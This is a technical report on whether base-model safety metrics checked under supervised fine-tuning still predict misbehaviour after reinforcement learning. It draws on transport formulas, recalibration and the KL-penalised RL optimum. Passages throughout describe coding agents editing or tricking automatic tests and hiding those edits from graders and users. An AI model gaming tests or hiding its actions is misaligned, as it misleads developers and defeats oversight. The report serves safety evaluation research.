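# Carrying base-model safety metrics over from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning

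## The question and the training stages it concerns

Developers build large language models in stages. The first and longest, pretraining, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. The later stages, called post-training, turn the base model into an assistant or an agent. A base-model safety metric is a number researchers measure before post-training to predict a safety outcome after it. They mostly check these metrics under supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example responses. Many current products also go through long reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model on its own attempts and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. A metric that predicts well under SFT can still predict badly under RL.

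Suppose a developer has two base models of the same size. On a questionnaire about how an AI system would act in tempting situations, model A picks the misaligned action (serving the system against its developers' intentions) 40% of the time, and model B 15%. A published study found that this questionnaire predicted behaviour after SFT. The developer wants to build a coding agent, and the plan includes weeks of RL against automatic tests. Does the study still give a reason to pick model B? It gives some reason, but how much depends on exactly what the study established, and on how the study's recipe (the full specification of a post-training run) and the developer's recipe each change a model's probabilities.

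### What a base-model score measures

A base model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying these probabilities token by token gives the probability of any continuation of a text. The model learns them from billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Most developers then add midtraining, a late stage on selected documents. A base model's training can include assistant-like material. For *Olmo 3* (2025), a fully documented open model family, the developers added instructions and worked reasoning to the midtraining data, which raised the average score on their base-model benchmarks from 48.8 to 50.7.

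A base model will continue a villain's speech as readily as a nurse's, so it has no single character to measure. Researchers therefore ask how it continues a text about an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, use the term "alignment prior" for the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model draws on when a prompt casts it in a particular role. With another model's help, they wrote 4,174 short scenarios that each offer one aligned and one misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the AI's own values. The prompt ends with "Answer: (", so that the next token should be the letter of an option. They averaged over eight versions of each prompt (four wordings, each with the options in both orders) because some wordings strongly biased the models towards the first option.

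*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026), which compares 120 base models with their post-trained versions, reports that base models put about 90% of their probability on the permitted answers when the prompt ended in a structured pattern, but below 10% when it ended in ordinary prose. In the second case, a researcher who compares the probabilities of the answers is comparing shares of less than 10% of the model's total probability.

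Researchers can also compare the log-probabilities of two whole responses instead of letters. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) takes a fixed pair of responses, one misaligned and one aligned, and subtracts the average log-probability per token of the aligned one from that of the misaligned one. If this difference rises after fine-tuning, the model's relative support for the misaligned text has grown. But according to the paper, the measure "does not directly estimate generated misalignment". A 100-token response that averages −2 per token, for example, has a probability of e⁻²⁰⁰, and the model may never write it or anything like it. The paper therefore also samples free responses of up to 600 tokens and has a second model grade them. A response counts as misaligned if its alignment grade is below 30 and its coherence grade is at least 70.

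Sampled responses come closest to what RL works with, because RL trains on samples. But they are a poor way to detect rare behaviour. If a model does something once in 10,000 responses, a researcher who draws 1,000 will most likely miss it.

### What each stage does to the probabilities

SFT trains on a fixed set of prompts and responses. Each update raises the probability of the given response, token by token, and since probabilities sum to one, the total probability of other responses to that prompt falls. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyzes a simplified model that first picks a strategy and then an answer. In that model, SFT run to convergence leaves probability only on the strategies demonstrated in the examples, while RL amplifies every strategy that already succeeds.

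Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the reference point. Neither response has to come from the model being trained. For the reasoning version of *Olmo 3*, the developers generated both with Qwen models, which belong to a different model family. DPO thus resembles SFT in that the developer can finalise all the text before training begins.

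In RL, the model writes the text it is trained on. It samples several responses to a prompt, called rollouts. Each response is scored, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely. In RL from human feedback, the score reflects human preferences, usually through a reward model trained to predict them. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program gives the score. *Olmo 3*'s mathematics checker returns 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise, and its code checker runs test cases. The algorithm then subtracts the average score for the prompt's group of responses from each response's score. If two of eight responses pass, the passing ones get +0.75 and the failing ones −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every response gets 0 and the group provides no training signal, so the developers drop it.

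To say how far any of this moves a model, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)],

in units called nats. Take a model that answers a certain prompt deceptively 10% of the time and honestly 90%, and suppose training brings both to 50%. The divergence of the new model from the old is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51 nats. No change would give zero. Swapping the two models in the formula gives about 0.37, so a reported KL distance means little without its direction. Many RL recipes include a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the starting model.

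KL divergence also describes the training objectives. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* that pretraining and SFT both minimise the KL divergence from a fixed body of data to the model. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) describes RL as minimising the divergence in the opposite direction, from the model to an optimal policy. For RL with pass-or-fail rewards, Huang and colleagues instead use the current model's own successful responses as the target, which usefully shows that the target moves. Each update slightly changes those responses, and the next round of training starts from the new ones, so a base-model score describes only the first distribution in the series.

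Huang and colleagues also prove that an idealised RL update multiplies the probabilities of all responses with the same reward by the same factor. This is a problem for safety because a program that solves the task and a program that merely tricks the tests both pass, so both become more likely by the same factor. Real updates are noisier, and the same paper shows that, under certain conditions, sampling noise alone lowers the expected variety of a model's responses when it trains repeatedly on its own output. Over a long run, one kind of success may therefore crowd out another even where the reward favours neither.

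### Why studies use SFT and products use RL

Cost is most of the explanation. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, published the computing time behind each stage of Olmo 3. For the 32-billion-parameter model the final runs took:

| Stage | GPU hours |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,050,287 |
| SFT on reasoning examples (two runs, later merged) | 18,070 |
| SFT on instruction examples | 647 |
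| DPO, instruction version | 775 |
| DPO, reasoning version | 661 |
| RLVR, instruction version | 5,706 |
| RLVR, reasoning version | 95,900 |

The RLVR run for the reasoning version cost almost 150 times as much as the instruction SFT. Morrison and colleagues found that more than 91% of the compute in every post-training stage went to experiments and failed runs. The RL run for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model initially took about 15 days, then six after the developers rebuilt their software. *Olmo 3* reports that the expense of RL kept them from testing all the datasets and algorithms they might have. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) likewise calls tuning across both SFT and RL prohibitively expensive.

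SFT also allows a cleaner experiment than RL. A researcher can train every base model on the same responses, so differences in the outcome come from the base models and from chance. Under RL, each model generates its own training text, so two base models soon learn from different data. However, SFT leaves out this feedback between a model and its training data, which could make a small initial difference grow.

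Tice and colleagues faced this trade-off. They spent most of their compute on base models, which took about 20,000 GPU hours each, and post-trained only with SFT and DPO. They list the absence of RLVR as a limitation. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), which collects findings on how trained behaviours generalise and survive, restricts its claims to SFT, "not post-training as a whole".

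The restriction would have mattered less two years ago. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), all post-training of that model, SFT and RL together, used 5,000 of 2.788 million GPU hours, under 0.2%. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a longer process. The developers train a separate expert for each domain, such as mathematics, coding or agent work, first with SFT and then with RL. They then train one unified model to match the experts' probabilities on text that the unified model writes itself. The unified model can therefore pick up behaviors that an expert learned during RL. Kang and colleagues treat SFT, then optional DPO, then RLVR as the industry standard for reasoning models.

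### Order, level and direction

"The score predicted behaviour after SFT" can mean several things, and the developer in the example does not need all of them.

The weakest useful claim is about order. It is that, across a set of models, those with worse scores tend to behave worse after training. Researchers usually measure this with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings match exactly. A claim about level, usually called calibration, is more demanding. It is that a score of 15%, for example, corresponds to a stated rate of misbehaviour in the finished model, and that this rate is roughly correct. A claim about direction is that, in a single comparison, such as between the same model with and without certain training documents, the version with the better score will also behave better after training.

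Suppose, with invented numbers, that a metric scores three base models at 40%, 30% and 15%, and that their misbehaviour rates after SFT are 20%, 15% and 7.5%. The metric ranks the models correctly, and halving its scores gives the right rates. Now suppose the rates after RL are 55%, 20% and 25%. The metric still orders two of the three pairs correctly, but a developer using it to choose between the second and third models would choose the wrong one, and halving the scores no longer gives anything close to the right rates. A correction fitted under one training recipe therefore can't be assumed to hold under another until someone checks it there.

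Differences between models can reverse direction during post-training, even without RL. Tice and colleagues added documents about misaligned AI to one model's training data, which raised its misalignment score as a base model from 45% to 51%. After identical SFT and DPO, that model showed less misalignment than the one without the added documents. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports a similar reversal between two reasoning models. IBM's Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview began with the higher safety score but gained only 0.02 from safety SFT, and a DeepSeek-based model trained on the same data overtook it. Neither was a base model, so the case is an analogy, but it shows that the order of two starting scores can change even under SFT, which researchers consider gentle.

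A team choosing between models A and B needs to know the direction of the difference in safety between them. A team applying a rule such as "release only if fewer than one session in a thousand goes wrong" needs to know the level, which here is the actual failure rate. A team discarding the worst of fifty data mixtures needs only their order.

### What "light" and "heavy" mean

"Light" and "heavy" have at least four meanings when applied to training, and a recipe can be light in one sense and heavy in another, so "light SFT against heavy RL" is an imprecise summary of the problem.

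SFT often takes more training steps than RL. In a reproduction of the small OLMo 2 1B model, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) lists 13,466 updates for SFT, 2,905 for DPO and 2,604 for each of two RLVR stages. For Olmo 3's reasoning model, however, RL used more compute than SFT. But RL can use a lot of compute and still produce only a modest amount of learning. Most of the compute in Olmo 3's case went to generating rollouts, which doesn't change the weights. Morrison and colleagues attribute 87% of the energy in the 32B model's reasoning-specific post-training to this step. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that a long task with a pass-or-fail reward may yield less than one bit of information per million tokens generated.

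KL distance seems a natural measure of how far training has moved a model's behaviour, and by this measure RL can change a model less than SFT does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with SFT and with RL. Even without a KL penalty, RL reached the same accuracy as SFT on the new task with a smaller KL shift, and it preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. KL distance on the new task accounted for about 71% of the variation in forgetting.

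Later work weakens that last result. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) describes an RL model that moved further in KL than its SFT counterpart but forgot less. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that larger KL distances went with more forgetting on one dataset, and that the relation was often reversed on another, though with only six runs per comparison. All of this work concerns lost abilities, not safety. KL has a further weakness as a safety measure because it is an average, so rare behaviour barely affects it. If a behaviour rises from 0.1% to 2% of responses, it becomes twenty times as common, but the KL is only about 0.04 nats, roughly the same as for a shift from an even split to 64–36.

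Reward pressure is how strongly and for how long a training recipe favours whatever scores well. It depends on the size of the rewards, the length of the run and the KL penalty, and it varies widely among recipes called RLVR. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) used a penalty coefficient of 0.1 for its 32B model, the 1B reproduction used 0.01, and the Olmo 3 team removed the penalty to allow freer updates. These coefficients are only loosely comparable because a penalty's effect depends on the scale of the rewards.

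More RL does not automatically mean more damage to safety, either. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) compared models before and after training across several base models, sizes and tasks. SFT raised their harmfulness scores substantially, while RLVR produced no detectable change. The second finding rests partly on high p-values, which do not show that there was no change. Still, the results are the opposite of what one would expect if SFT were less damaging to safety than RL.

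## What must hold before a finding carries over to a new setting

Whether a result found under SFT still holds under RL is a question of external validity. A drug trial may measure the effect correctly for the patients who enrolled, but its estimate may be wrong for patients who are older or sicker. Statisticians call a study internally valid if it gets the effect right for the population it sampled, and externally valid for a particular target population if the effect also holds there. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2021) divides external validity into generalizability, when the study population is part of the target population, and transportability, when it lies at least partly outside. If every model in a study went through SFT only, applying the result to an RL-trained agent is a matter of transportability.

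A clean experiment does not guarantee that its finding will carry over to a new setting. According to Degtiar and Rose, the error from running a randomised trial on unrepresentative people can exceed the error from not randomising at all. The cleaner design of SFT experiments therefore makes their findings more reliable only for SFT.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that most writing on the subject lists threats, or things that could go wrong when researchers apply a result to a new setting. They write that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". They instead ask which assumptions, if true, would justify applying the result there, and they provide a notation for stating them.

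### Reweighting by the target's mix of cases

Their first example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect in each age group. New York's population is older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, a researcher can get New York's overall result by averaging the Los Angeles results with New York's age shares as weights. With P for Los Angeles and P′ for New York, this is the transport formula

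P′(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P′(z),

where the sum runs over the age groups z. The expression do(x) means that the experimenter sets the treatment to x, as opposed to observing who happens to take it. The first factor on the right comes from the trial and the second from ordinary population data, so nobody has to run a trial in New York.

The same arithmetic applies to a language model. Suppose a model misbehaves on 2% of chat prompts and on 10% of agentic prompts, where it acts through tools over many steps. On an evaluation set with 80% chat and 20% agentic prompts, it misbehaves 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6% of the time. If the mix in the product will be 30% chat and 70% agentic, the expected rate for the same model is 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 10% = 7.6%, more than double the rate on the evaluation set.

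A change in the mix of prompts can also reverse a comparison. A second model with rates of 3% and 7% does slightly worse than the first on the evaluation set (3.8% against 3.6%) but better in the product (5.8% against 7.6%). A developer who only wants to rank two models therefore still has to consider what prompts the models will face.

The calculation is valid only if the rates within each stratum (here, each type of prompt) stay the same, which depends on choosing the right strata. In an example from Pearl and Bareinboim, researchers don't know people's ages, so they group them by language skill, which is only correlated with age. A New Yorker and an Angeleno with the same skill may differ widely in age and so respond differently to the treatment. The label "agentic" could have the same problem. Suppose the 10% is an average of 4% on short web searches and 16% on long coding tasks, in equal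 numbers. If all the product's agentic work is long coding, the correct overall rate is 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 16% = 11.8%. A developer who used 10% for agentic prompts would get 7.6%, which is about a third too low.

Reweighting also needs some data from every stratum. Degtiar and Rose list this among the standard assumptions and call it positivity, meaning that each kind of case in the target must have had some chance of entering the study. For example, an evaluation with no long coding tasks gives no rate for those tasks, so reweighting cannot account for them.

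The weights may be hard to know in advance. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) notes that what a user types next can depend on the model's responses, the interface and the workflow. If users give longer tasks to a more capable agent, the mix of prompts is partly an effect of the model. Pearl and Bareinboim's more general formula allows for this by using the mix that arises once the treatment is in place. A developer can't get that mix from last year's usage logs.

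### Selection diagrams

Pearl and Bareinboim track what differs between two settings with what they call a selection diagram. This is a causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effect, plus a square node, S, for each mechanism that might differ. Each S has an arrow into the variable that its mechanism determines. In the two-cities example, an S points at age. No S points at the outcome, because they assume that people of the same age respond alike in both cities.

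So researchers need to justify each arrow from S that they leave out. If they drew one into every variable out of caution, they would be treating the two settings as having nothing in common, and no result could carry over.

Data alone cannot show where the arrows in a causal diagram go. If New Yorkers score higher on language skill than people in Los Angeles, they may be older, or they may be the same age but have learned earlier. The Los Angeles result needs adjusting only in the first case. If age wasn't measured, both explanations fit the same statistics, so choosing between them requires knowing how the difference came about.

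Transporting a result is difficult when S points directly at the outcome. In the simplest such diagram, X → Y ← S, the target result has to come from target data, and the original experiment adds nothing. If an unmeasured factor also affects both X and Y, observational data from the target is not enough, and someone has to run an experiment there. To prove that a result cannot be transported, one constructs two causal models that match on all the available data but give different results for the target. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) provides a procedure for deciding whether a result can be transported, given any selection diagram.

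### Why a new recipe is the troublesome case

The outcome here is whether a finished model misbehaves on a given prompt. It depends on the base model, the prompt, and how post-training changed the model's probabilities. Switching from imitating chosen responses to rewarding the model's own attempts changes how a base model and a prompt produce behaviour, so the training recipe belongs in the diagram as an S node pointing at the outcome. The switch may also change the mix of cases, because developers use long RL mainly for reasoning and agents, but correcting for the mix would not account for the larger problem of the changed process.

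Suppose the developer of the model with rates of 2% on non-agentic prompts and 10% on agentic prompts after SFT applies RL to the same base model instead. If the automatic tests are hard to cheat, the rates might become 1% and 4%, which gives 3.1% in a product with 70% agentic prompts. If the tests are easy to cheat, the rates might become 1% and 25%, which gives 17.8%. The SFT measurements are consistent with both outcomes, and reweighting them gives 7.6% in either case. Ten times as many SFT measurements would make the 7.6% estimate more precise but no closer to the actual rate under RL.

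Pearl and Bareinboim do not discuss AI training, and drawing a recipe as an S node is an extension of their method. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, come closest to making the same point about language models. They write ψ for a training recipe, a for a change to it, such as adding a data source, and y for an outcome. The effect of the change is

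τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ],

the average outcome with the change minus the average outcome without it. Because ψ is part of the definition, adding a set of documents before SFT and adding them before RL have two separate effects. König and colleagues treat the gap between such effects as a question of external validity. Their examples concern training loss, benchmark scores and privacy, so applying the definition to safety metrics under SFT and RL is again an extension, though a short one.

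König and colleagues survey the evidence and find it mixed. Developers successfully predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs that used a thousandth of the compute. But several groups found that such scaling laws hold only while the composition of the pretraining data stays the same, and conclusions about which data to select can fail when other training settings change. König and colleagues conclude that low-compute runs cannot by themselves establish whether a result carries over to another training recipe, so someone has to check it in the target setting.

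König and colleagues also describe a failure of construct validity, in which a fine-tuning experiment measures a different effect from the one in question. Privacy researchers often fine-tune a model on documents for several passes to learn how much it would leak if it had seen them during pretraining. Pretraining usually passes over a document once, and a model tends to forget what it saw early on, so the fine-tuning experiments overestimate the leakage. An SFT experiment that stands in for RL could fail in the same way.

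The mechanism may not change much. For example, a short RL run with a strong KL penalty may leave a model close to where SFT left it. An S node marks a possible difference in the mechanism but does not indicate its size.

In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) tested whether the measured differences between two settings indicate the size of the unmeasured ones. They used 680 studies from two projects in which laboratories at 65 sites repeated the same social-science experiments. Adjusting for participants' age, gender, education, income and politics did not account for the differences in results between sites. But when both quantities were standardised, the unexplained part was often smaller than the measured difference in participants, which gave them a usable bound. They limit this finding to studies whose organisers try to keep everything the same and deviate in many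 small, accidental ways. A switch from SFT to RL is a large and deliberate change, so there is little reason to expect their bound to hold for it.

### Units, treatments, outcomes and contexts

Social scientists classify the differences between a study and its target along four dimensions: units, treatments, outcomes and contexts. Degtiar and Rose use the same four under slightly different names. The middle column below gives their medical examples, and the right-hand column is this report's own extension to base-model safety metrics.

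| Dimension | Example from medicine | Counterpart for a safety metric |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Patients' characteristics | Base models, with their size, training data and abilities |
| Treatments | Dosage, timing, staff training | Post-training recipes |
| Outcomes | Length of follow-up | Safety outcomes, such as questionnaire answers or actions in a long session |
| Contexts | Region, type of health centre | Deployment, with its users, tools and oversight |

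According to Degtiar and Rose, most statistical methods for generalizing results correct for differences in units and assume that treatments, outcomes and settings match. A developer applying an SFT study to an RL-trained coding agent often faces differences in all four. The study may have used smaller base models and a different training recipe, and it may have measured multiple-choice answers in chat, while the developer cares about the actions of a product that edits files. Weighting the study's models to resemble the developer's own would address only the difference in base models.

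Other assignments than the table's can also be sensible, depending on the question. The recipe is the treatment when the question is what RL does to a given base model. When the question is whether adding documents about well-behaved AI makes models safer, the documents are the treatment, and the post-training that follows is part of the setting. König and colleagues use the second arrangement, with one change to a recipe as the treatment and the rest of the recipe as its setting.

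In practice, it matters more whether the training recipe varied within the study. Social scientists can adjust for a variable that varied, which they call a matter of composition, but the study has no data on the effect of a variable that stayed constant, which they call a matter of context. If 5 of 40 models in a study went through RL, researchers can roughly estimate how the metric performs under RL. If none did, the positivity assumption fails for the variable the developer wants to change. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), written for trials of people using AI, likewise advises readers to treat a single study as evidence about "a specific configuration".

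### Measuring what the recipe acts through

A finding can still carry over if the recipe affects the outcome only through something the developer can measure. Pearl and Bareinboim's example is a surrogate endpoint, a quick measurement such as cholesterol that stands in for a slow outcome such as heart disease. Suppose the new population differs only in how its cholesterol responds to a drug. S then points at cholesterol and not at heart disease. Researchers can keep the trial's heart disease results at each cholesterol level and reweight them by the levels observed among people in the new population who take the drug.

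A developer might use the rate of test-editing, in which a coding agent alters the tests it is supposed to pass, to predict how often an RL-trained model hides something from its user. Suppose that, after SFT, the model hides something in 30% of the sessions in which it edits tests and in 1% of the others. It edits tests in 5% of sessions, so it hides something in about 2.5% overall. A brief check of the RL-trained version finds test-editing in 40% of sessions. If the 30% and 1% rates still hold, the model should hide something in 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 1% = 12.6% of sessions. Predicting the rate this way saves work because a program can detect edited tests, while a person may have to read a whole session to notice that the model hid something.

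The prediction fails if the recipe also affects the outcome in another way. Suppose RL also rewards hiding the edits, because a grader penalises the ones it detects, and this raises the 30% to 60%. The true rate is then 24.6%, almost twice the prediction. To discover this, the developer would have to read at least some sessions from the RL-trained model.

### Recalibration with a little target data

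Data from the new setting need not replace the old result. Formulas that doctors use to estimate a patient's risk often still rank patients well after their risk estimates become inaccurate. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in cardiac surgery, describes calibration (how accurate the estimated risks are) as independent of discrimination (how well a score ranks patients).

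*Evaluation of a five-year predicted survival model for cystic fibrosis* tests a survival formula on later groups of patients. The formula's C-index, a common measure of ranking that is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for a perfect order, was 0.89 in the original test group and between 0.87 and 0.91 in the later ones. But the predicted risk of death had become too low. For patients from 1999–2004, correcting it meant adding 0.74 to the log-odds, which roughly doubles the odds and raises a predicted risk of 10% to about 19%. The evaluation attributes the growing error partly to its own handling of patients who received transplants, so the disease itself may not have changed.

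The usual repair, recalibration, adjusts the old prediction with two numbers:

log-odds (new) = a + b × log-odds (old).

The intercept a moves all predictions up or down, and the slope b spreads them out or draws them together. *A Return-to-Work Prognostic Model for Orthopaedic Trauma Patients (WORRK)* made the smallest adjustment, changing only the intercept. It fixed b at 1, kept all the original coefficients, and estimated separate intercepts for predicting whether injured patients would still be off work at 3 and 12 months. In *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis*, which concerns lung inflammation after radiotherapy, a new intercept brought the average error from 1.805 to −0.045, where zero is ideal. A new slope then improved the fit further. Neither step improved the ranking of patients, because the formula preserves their order when the slope is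 positive.

For a safety metric, the equivalent would be to train a few base models with the RL recipe, measure how they behave, and use the results to correct the metric's predictions for the rest. Suppose a metric calibrated under SFT predicts misbehaviour rates of 20%, 15% and 7.5% for three models, and RL triples the odds for each, raising the rates to about 43%, 35% and 20%. Training one of the models with RL would then be enough to correct the predictions for the other two. None of the clinical papers proposes this use. The correction works only if RL multiplies every model's odds by about the same factor, but under a KL penalty the factor depends on how the reward treats the behaviour.

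If the factor differs between models, recalibration may not help. In the invented example from the first section, the three models' rates after RL were 55%, 20% and 25%, and no choice of a and b can swap only the last two. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* likewise warns that in medicine, when predictors work differently in the new setting, researchers may have to estimate their effects again. This takes far more data than estimating a new intercept.

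A correction estimated in other settings can also be wrong for a new one. *Individual participant data validation of the PICNICC prediction model for febrile neutropenia* refitted the model's slope for each study of children with cancer and fever, but used a single intercept pooled across the studies. The model still predicted 1.44 times as many infections as occurred, though the confidence interval was wide (0.83 to 2.05). A correction averaged over several RL recipes might likewise suit none of them.

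How much data a developer needs from the new setting depends on the claim. If one model misbehaves in 40% of sessions and another in 15%, about 50 sessions from each will usually reveal the difference. To show with 95% confidence that a model misbehaves in fewer than one session in a thousand, the developer needs about 3,000 sessions with no failures. These counts account only for random variation in which sessions the developer samples. Two training runs with the same recipe can also produce different models, and measuring that variation requires repeating the training.

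### Settling for the direction

A developer who cannot predict the size of an effect may still be able to predict its sign. For example, to predict whether a set of midtraining documents will lower misbehaviour after post-training, the developer could use a method from social science and measure the effect under deliberately varied conditions. If the documents lower misbehaviour in every condition tested, they will also lower it in an untested condition, as long as the effect there lies between the smallest and largest effects measured.

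Requiring a clear result under every condition can be too strict, so statisticians also use a partial conjunction test of whether the effect is present in at least r of K conditions. One version sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the r-th by K − r + 1. Any result lower than the one before it is raised to match. Suppose researchers test the documents under five recipes and get one-sided p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.010, 0.020 and 0.30. The adjusted values are 0.005, 0.016, 0.030, 0.040 and 0.30. The fourth is below the usual 5% threshold, which is evidence that the documents help under at least four of the five recipes.

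When applied to recipes, the method depends on the planned recipe's effect lying within the tested range. Testing five SFT recipes with different learning rates does little to show that this holds for a long RL run. A better set would include RL runs with weaker and stronger reward pressure than the planned one, although the developer would still be judging, without proof, that the planned run's effect will fall between theirs.

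A claim about how models rank may also carry over when the general rules don't permit it. Pearl and Bareinboim's rules allow for the worst case, in which any variable may alter the effect of any other, and they note that assuming a monotonic relationship can permit further transfers. If RL always leaves the model with the worse score behaving worse, whatever else differs between the models, the ranking carries over even when nobody can predict the rates. This assumption is open to doubt for the developer choosing between models A and B. Model B has the better score, but if it is also the more skilful programmer, it may find flaws in the automatic tests that model A would miss, and RL would then reward it for using them.

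## How reward optimisation changes the odds of a rare behaviour

Recalibration assumes that RL multiplies every model's odds of misbehaving by about the same factor. If training under a KL penalty finds the best possible solution, this factor can be derived from the extra reward the misbehaviour earns and the strength of the penalty. It can be 1 on some prompts and in the millions on others. Real runs don't find the best possible solution, so the actual factor can be larger or smaller than the derived one.

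### The best solution under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt. Let π₀(y) be the probability of response y when RL begins, π(y) its probability after training, and r(y) its reward. RL with a KL penalty of strength β tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln [π(y)/π₀(y)].

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence of the trained model from the starting one.

Now move a tiny amount of probability from one response to another. Each unit of probability that response y gains adds

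r(y) − β ln [π(y)/π₀(y)] − β

to J, and each unit that the other response loses subtracts the same expression for that response. At the maximum no such move can raise J, so the expression must have the same value for every response. Its last term is constant anyway, so r(y) − β ln [π(y)/π₀(y)] equals some number c for all y. Solving for π(y) gives π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) exp(−c/β). Probabilities sum to one, so the last factor must be 1/Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β). The optimum is therefore

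π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The new probability is the old one times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same result with a Lagrange multiplier.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula as Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. A small β corresponds to strong evidence, which can overwhelm the prior. With no penalty, the prior has no effect, and any model that puts all its probability on the highest-reward responses is optimal. The paper also separates choosing a target distribution from getting a model to match it, and the derivation determines only the target.

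Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a compact proof that the target is unique by rewriting the objective as

J(π) = β [ln Z − KL(π‖π*)].

KL divergence is zero only between identical distributions, so π* is the unique optimum. If a model cannot represent π* exactly, the best policy it can represent is the one that minimises KL(π‖π*).

RL usually follows some SFT, so π₀ is rarely the base model. A base-model metric is therefore informative about the result of RL only to the extent that the differences it measures remain after SFT.

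### The effect on a rare behaviour

Suppose that every response showing some misbehaviour earns Δ more reward than every response without it. Dividing the total probability of the misbehaving responses by that of the others cancels Z and leaves

new odds = old odds × exp(Δ/β).

With Δ = 1, the difference between passing and failing a test, the formula gives these rates:

| β | Odds multiplied by | Rate starting from 0.01% | Rate starting from 1% |
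|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.03% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.07% | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 1.5% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 69% | 99.6% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Lowering β from 0.2 to 0.05 takes a behaviour that starts at one response in 10,000 from rare to nearly universal. It reaches 50% of responses when β equals Δ divided by the natural logarithm of the initial odds against it. With Δ = 1, that threshold is 1/9.21, or about 0.109. For a behaviour that starts at one in a million, the threshold is about 0.072. Making the behaviour a hundred times rarer before RL therefore offsets only about a one-third reduction in β, because the threshold depends on the logarithm of the odds.

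*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) gives a reason to expect such rare possibilities. A model trained by imitation is uncertain about what its demonstrators would do, so it assigns some probability to actions they would never take, and an optimiser can exploit these. As a remedy, the paper proposes a more pessimistic imitator that asks a human for help when uncertain. *Physics of RL*, a toy model of how reward-seeking reasoning emerges, describes a similar trade-off in which more diverse RL tasks make up for a lower starting probability.

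The table applies only where all the other responses fail. On a coding prompt, a model might instead solve the task honestly 20% of the time, trick the tests 0.01% of the time and otherwise fail. Honest solutions and tricks both earn a reward of 1. At β = 0.2, the formula raises honest solutions to 97.3% and tricks to 0.049%. Tricks never exceed 0.05%, however small β becomes, because their ratio to honest solutions stays the same. On a prompt that the model cannot solve honestly, tricks rise from 0.01% to 1.5% at β = 0.2 and to nearly 100% at β = 0.05.

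Programming skill therefore helps a model find flaws in the tests, but it also leaves fewer prompts on which the model can pass only by exploiting a flaw.

### How the ranking of two models can reverse

This example uses new, invented rates for models A and B. Misbehaviour earns 1 more reward than any alternative on half of all prompts and makes no difference to the reward on the other half. Model A misbehaves on 10% of the prompts where misbehaviour makes no difference and on 0.01% of those where it earns more. For model B, the rates are 4% and 1%. A metric that averages over all prompts gives 5.0% for model A and 2.5% for model B, so model B looks twice as safe.

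If SFT halves every rate, the averages become 2.5% for model A and 1.25% for model B, and the order stays the same. At the RL optimum, the rates stay the same on the prompts where misbehaviour doesn't affect reward, while the rates on the other half follow the table above. At β = 0.2, model A's average is (10% + 1.5%)/2, or about 5.7%, and model B's is (4% + 60%)/2, or 32%, which is more than five times as high.

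| Stage | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| After SFT | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| After RL, β = 1 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| After RL, β = 0.5 | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| After RL, β = 0.2 | 5.7% | 32% |
| After RL, β = 0.1 | 39% | 52% |
| After RL, β = 0.05 | 55% | 52% |

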